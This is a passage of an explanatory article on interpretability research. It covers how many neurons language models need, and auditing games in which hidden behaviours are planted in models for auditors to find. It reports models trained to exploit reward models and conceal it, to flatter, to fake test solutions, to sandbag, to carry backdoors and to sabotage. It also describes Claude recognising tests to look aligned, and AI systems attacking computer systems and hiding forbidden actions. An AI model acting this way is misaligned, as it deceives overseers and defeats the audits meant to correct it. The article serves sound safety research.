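| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The dense models also needed a much larger share than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Part of the difference is that their figure excludes the neurons in their model's shared expert, which runs for every token and which they left untouched. If those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% when all the neurons are ranked together.

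inneratom-ai also checked whether expert neurons look specialised only because the router has already sorted the text, as may have happened in Herbst and colleagues' study. In two mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary clustering method sorted the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those clusters. The study had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

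Individual neurons may still be readable, but there are too many of them to read. If a model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, and each has a good ten-word description, the descriptions for that token would come to nearly three million words.

The 200 neurons that were enough for choosing between "have" and "has" don't contradict these numbers, because that circuit only had to preserve one preference in sentences built from a few templates. The 23-model study required preserving nearly all of a model's predictive ability on every kind of text it was given. Small circuits are therefore good evidence that a few neurons can account for a particular behavior, but they don't show that the whole model is small in a way that would help someone understand it.

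### Which text the tests use

The choice of text affects every result so far. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that people study models' mechanisms largely to foresee surprising and harmful behaviour, so explanations should be tested on unusual text. The post suggests several kinds:

- sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt
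- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

The average loss can hide failures on rare text. If one passage in 10,000 is an attempt to get around the safeguards, and removing the weak activations doubles the loss on those passages, the average loss rises by only about 0.01%, too little to notice in a total increase of 2.9%. The weak activations could therefore be essential in the cases that matter most for safety.

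A more specific concern comes from 2021 work, cited by Shone and Dunlap, which found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A neuron that seems to detect Colorado in encyclopedia articles might do something else in computer code. But unusual text does not necessarily make neurons less readable. Tigges and colleagues' third test produced activity beyond anything in their collection, so the descriptions held up in at least one unfamiliar setting, although the team chose that text to suit the descriptions.

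testingthewaters proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This is harder than it sounds. Anyone who reads "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" can predict "Austin" without looking at a single neuron.

### Readable parts and an understood whole

Cammarata's essay drew strong criticism before the technical papers appeared. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

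The November papers resolve part of Potts's complaint by replacing a hunch with measurements, but they don't resolve Hilton's. The 0.01% estimate is a judgement, because there is no agreed way to count a model's workings. It is still compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label every neuron correctly without knowing how any two of them work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form close to a trillion pairs.

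The Dallas example shows that good labels can still leave much of a circuit unexplained. Arora and colleagues grouped and explained only 23 of the 257 neurons they found. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections. For subject-verb agreement, they started with 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of the connections between them to reach 80% faithfulness. Like the graphs made with transcoders, that circuit doesn't explain the attention patterns.

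The connections are also hard to read because neurons communicate through the residual stream. The strength of the connection between two neurons depends on how closely the direction the first writes in matches the direction the later one reads from. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even perfectly readable parts would have to communicate this way. If the stream is in superposition, as Linsefors believes, many pairs of neurons will be slightly connected by accident, and some of these interference weights are useless or harmful to the model.

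Accidental connections between neurons can matter because their effects add up. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so one accidental connection is tiny compared with a deliberate one with a similarity of 1. But if 10,000 unrelated neurons are active with equal strength, their accidental effects typically add up to about 1.6. Training presumably arranges the directions to reduce this interference, so the real total should be smaller. Even so, someone who lists only the strong connections may leave out weak ones that matter together.

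A different problem arises when many neurons contribute to the same answer. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of "Austin", and the runner-up is 4 points behind. Switching off one of them, or even three, doesn't change the answer. Each neuron may have an accurate label, such as "Texas government", but the answer depends on how many of them are active and on what all the other neurons add to the runner-up's score. Shone and Dunlap found that disrupting a fact requires changing many neurons, which suggests that language models often work like this.

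Small errors in the descriptions can also add up. If an explanation relies on 23 neurons and each description is right 95% of the time, all 23 will be right at once only 31% of the time, assuming independent errors. Backup neurons would make the explanation more robust but also longer.

Cammarata doesn't claim to have solved these problems and, according to *Media Monitor*, said that some people had taken the essay too far. The argument is that readable neurons let researchers study the model itself instead of an approximation. If the neuron results hold up, that is a real advantage over using an SAE, which leaves part of the model's activity unexplained before anyone starts tracing a circuit.

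To explain what a language model does, researchers would also have to find what its neurons compute together. Nanda and colleagues did this for the modular addition network when they found the formula that its 512 neurons computed. A list of what each neuron responded to would not have explained how the network added. Researchers now have something like such a list for a growing number of neurons in language models. They have the equivalent of the formula for only a few narrow tasks, and nobody knows whether one exists for most of what these models do.

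## Models with planted behaviours

If someone proposes that a neuron in a language model detects Colorado, researchers can test the predictions that follow, but they can't look up what the neuron is really for. One way around this is to train a behaviour into a model on purpose, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. This tests whether people can discover something true and important about a model, but they don't have to explain the rest of the network and may find the behaviour without looking inside it at all.

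### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers taught their language model to exploit flaws in reward models. For example, it learned from invented documents that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then added chocolate to dishes that didn't call for it. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

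Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some teams had used interpretability tools productively, but that the methods still needed to scale.

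The game doesn't show how much those tools contributed, because the fourth team had no access to the training data or the weights. The invented documents described the reward models' flaws in plain English, so a team that could search them only had to think of the right thing to search for.

After playing the game once, people know the answer, so they can't replay it with different tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) had AI agents play it instead. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning.

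A newer tool may reduce auditors' need for a model's training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn the model's activity at some point in the residual stream into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method produces the words directly. AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

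The training rewards a description for helping the second copy rebuild the activity, whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle use their choice of words to pass information that a human reader would miss, much as a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

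### Fifty-six models to audit

A single game can't show whether an auditing tool works on other models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect.

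The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Others trained on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to stop. Some models trained on answers rewritten to remove the confession. For the others, training also penalised the original confessions, which made these models more secretive. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions gave 56 models.

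The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tools were more inventive ways of questioning the model:

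| Tool added to chat | What the model has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a piece of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User messages | Write what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer that someone else has started | 51.6% |

In all three cases, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often didn't use them, and in two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, it never tried that technique.

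Sheshadri and colleagues compared these with five tools that use a model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Whether such tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of an internal tool on success |
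|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers | Almost none |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Even in the one group where internal tools helped, text completion did much better, with a success rate of 86.6%. The worst internal tool changed the model's activity to make the model more honest. This led models to report faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

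Some successes do not show in the averages. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about policy, and found the bias in eight runs. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion. But this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the internal tools may have been unusually well suited to it.

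At other times, the agent had the evidence but misunderstood it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was writing the expected answers directly into its code. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the agent's skill. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

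### Neurons as auditing tools

Unlike AuditBench, Shone and Dunlap tested individual neurons in the second part of their November 2026 study, using open models. They chose neurons based on the text that activates each neuron, its automated description, and the words that the J-lens associates with its output.

Shone and Dunlap first used the neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found with SAE features. Neurons have the advantage when nobody has collected labelled examples, because someone can read the descriptions, pick the neurons that seem relevant and use them immediately. This only works if the descriptions are reasonably accurate. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer a model's behaviour, which worked about as well as trained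 methods.

For auditing, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model, one given further training for a particular purpose, with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. In others, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model misbehave more generally. A third group had picked up traits from another model's output that seemed unrelated to those traits. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which may be why descriptions of the original neurons are still useful afterwards.

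In their last experiment, Shone and Dunlap studied a flaw that nobody had planted. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been trained this way to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining the neurons helped them see how it was hidden, and some of the mechanisms resembled backdoors. This fits with Lee and colleagues' 2025 finding that a few steps of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that unlearning had suppressed.

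Auditors can also use fine-tuning to test for a suspected behaviour without understanding the network. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a model to show the behaviour and measures how quickly it learns, since a model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. The method adjusts only some of the model's parameters, and its reliability depends heavily on how many. The auditor needs access to the weights and must already suspect the right behaviour.

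### What a success proves

When an auditor finds a planted behaviour, the method has passed a test it could easily have failed. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity. A fault that developed gradually from many kinds of training data might be more spread out.

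Some of the best tools in AuditBench seem to have found traces of the training used to plant the behaviours. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it prompted them to produce similar documents. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. That gave the agent a strong clue, but a model that became biased by accident might not have such distinctive users in its training data.

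Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning has a similar limitation. It works when someone has the original model and the fault appeared later, but it may not reveal a fault that the original already had.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the models to hide them. A model that flatters people because users rewarded flattery may have no tendency to deny it. The agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

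Deliberate underperformance has been especially hard to detect. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors had to distinguish models that did badly on purpose from models that were less capable. Questioning the models wasn't enough, and simple ways of examining their activity weren't reliable either. Further training restored the full performance of the models that were underperforming on purpose, but it also improved some of the honest models, so using it as a test could lead to false accusations.

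AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for wrong guesses. A developer with a real model would have to work out which of the agent's ten guesses was right, if any. The agent also gets no credit for finding faults that Llama may have had of its own. A 2026 game at Anthropic included two ordinary models alongside three trained to sabotage the company's work, so a human auditor working with an AI agent could also wrongly accuse a harmless model. The three sabotaging models did not try to hide, so the game tested whether an audit works in easy cases.

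Finding one fault gives little information about whether there are others. Suppose a model has five faults and an audit has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently. The audit has a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, but only a 3% chance of finding all five. An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. If half of all models have a hidden fault, and an audit catches 58% of those models with no false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 30% chance of having a fault. If the audit catches only 22%, the chance is about 44%.

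Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant certain behaviours in a model so that no efficient test will find them. The proof concerns behaviours deliberately designed to escape detection, so it doesn't imply that faults from ordinary training are equally well hidden.

### Laboratories choose practical aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team regards auditing games as a good test of whether researchers understand a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025), the team announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to problems that bear more directly on safety. It now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", such as finding a model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour.

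Its main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracting it raised the rate to about 8%. The team fixed the safety test while understanding very little of the model. They took the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

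The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. It saw no sign that the errors in sparse autoencoders would disappear. When researchers ablate, or switch off, one part of a model, other parts compensate, so the result can be misleading. The behaviours that matter most now often involve long reasoning and many steps of action, which are hard to explain with existing methods. The team acknowledged some progress on models designed to be readable, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the best models.

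The team advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. The AuditBench results support this, at least for the models and agent in that study. The team also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. The team doesn't want others to abandon full reverse-engineering, which it calls "one bet among several", but thinks that this work should also be judged by its results on practical tasks.

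Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of detail.

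One reason is that developers may be losing an easier way to watch their models. They can currently read much of a model's reasoning because the model writes it down. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its models' internal activity, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

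### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal a few days after DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal view and not OpenAI's position, compares practical methods to debugging a program by adding lines that print a few values. Each printout reveals a little, and the overall picture can be confusing or wrong. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals several false assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. Gao thinks that kind of understanding would matter most when a model's behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is secretly scheming.

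The other part of the argument is that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell whether it will work on a very different future model. Similarly, someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Gao expects many practical methods to fail at some point, and thinks a deeper understanding would at least give some warning.

DeepMind's team worried that ambitious research lacks good ways to measure progress. Gao disagrees, and points out that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, which leaves plenty of room to improve. One such test would be to replace a model's activity with activity predicted from written explanations, without making the model worse. Tigges and colleagues have since taken a step towards this by simulating single neurons.

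To show progress, Gao compares a well-known circuit from 2022 with the circuits in weight-sparse models. The older circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't cover the MLP layers. The newer ones explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison slightly favours the newer circuits because they come from models trained to be readable, as Gao partly acknowledges. Drori's later experiments also showed that pruning can find small circuits that the full model doesn't use. Gao hopes researchers could eventually produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use what they learn to tackle GPT-2.

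A commenter on the post doubted that people can fully understand a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording gave a similar reason. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure in the network that might change the answer. Strong evidence would be a weaker goal, but the commenter thought that it would be hard to get too, and wasn't sure why anyone would still call that goal ambitious.

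The same difficulty applies to audits. To show that a model has no hidden faults, an auditor would need to know that nothing important remained unexplained. Practical methods aren't designed to show this, and full understanding could show it only if the commenter is wrong. Gao accepts that the goal may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that developers who use an internal signal to choose which models to keep, or who train against it, encourage models that evade it. The commenter thought a deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would let developers correct the cause of a problem. In AuditBench, the researchers did not train the models to evade internal tools, but those tools still stopped helping once the researchers had penalised the models for confessing.
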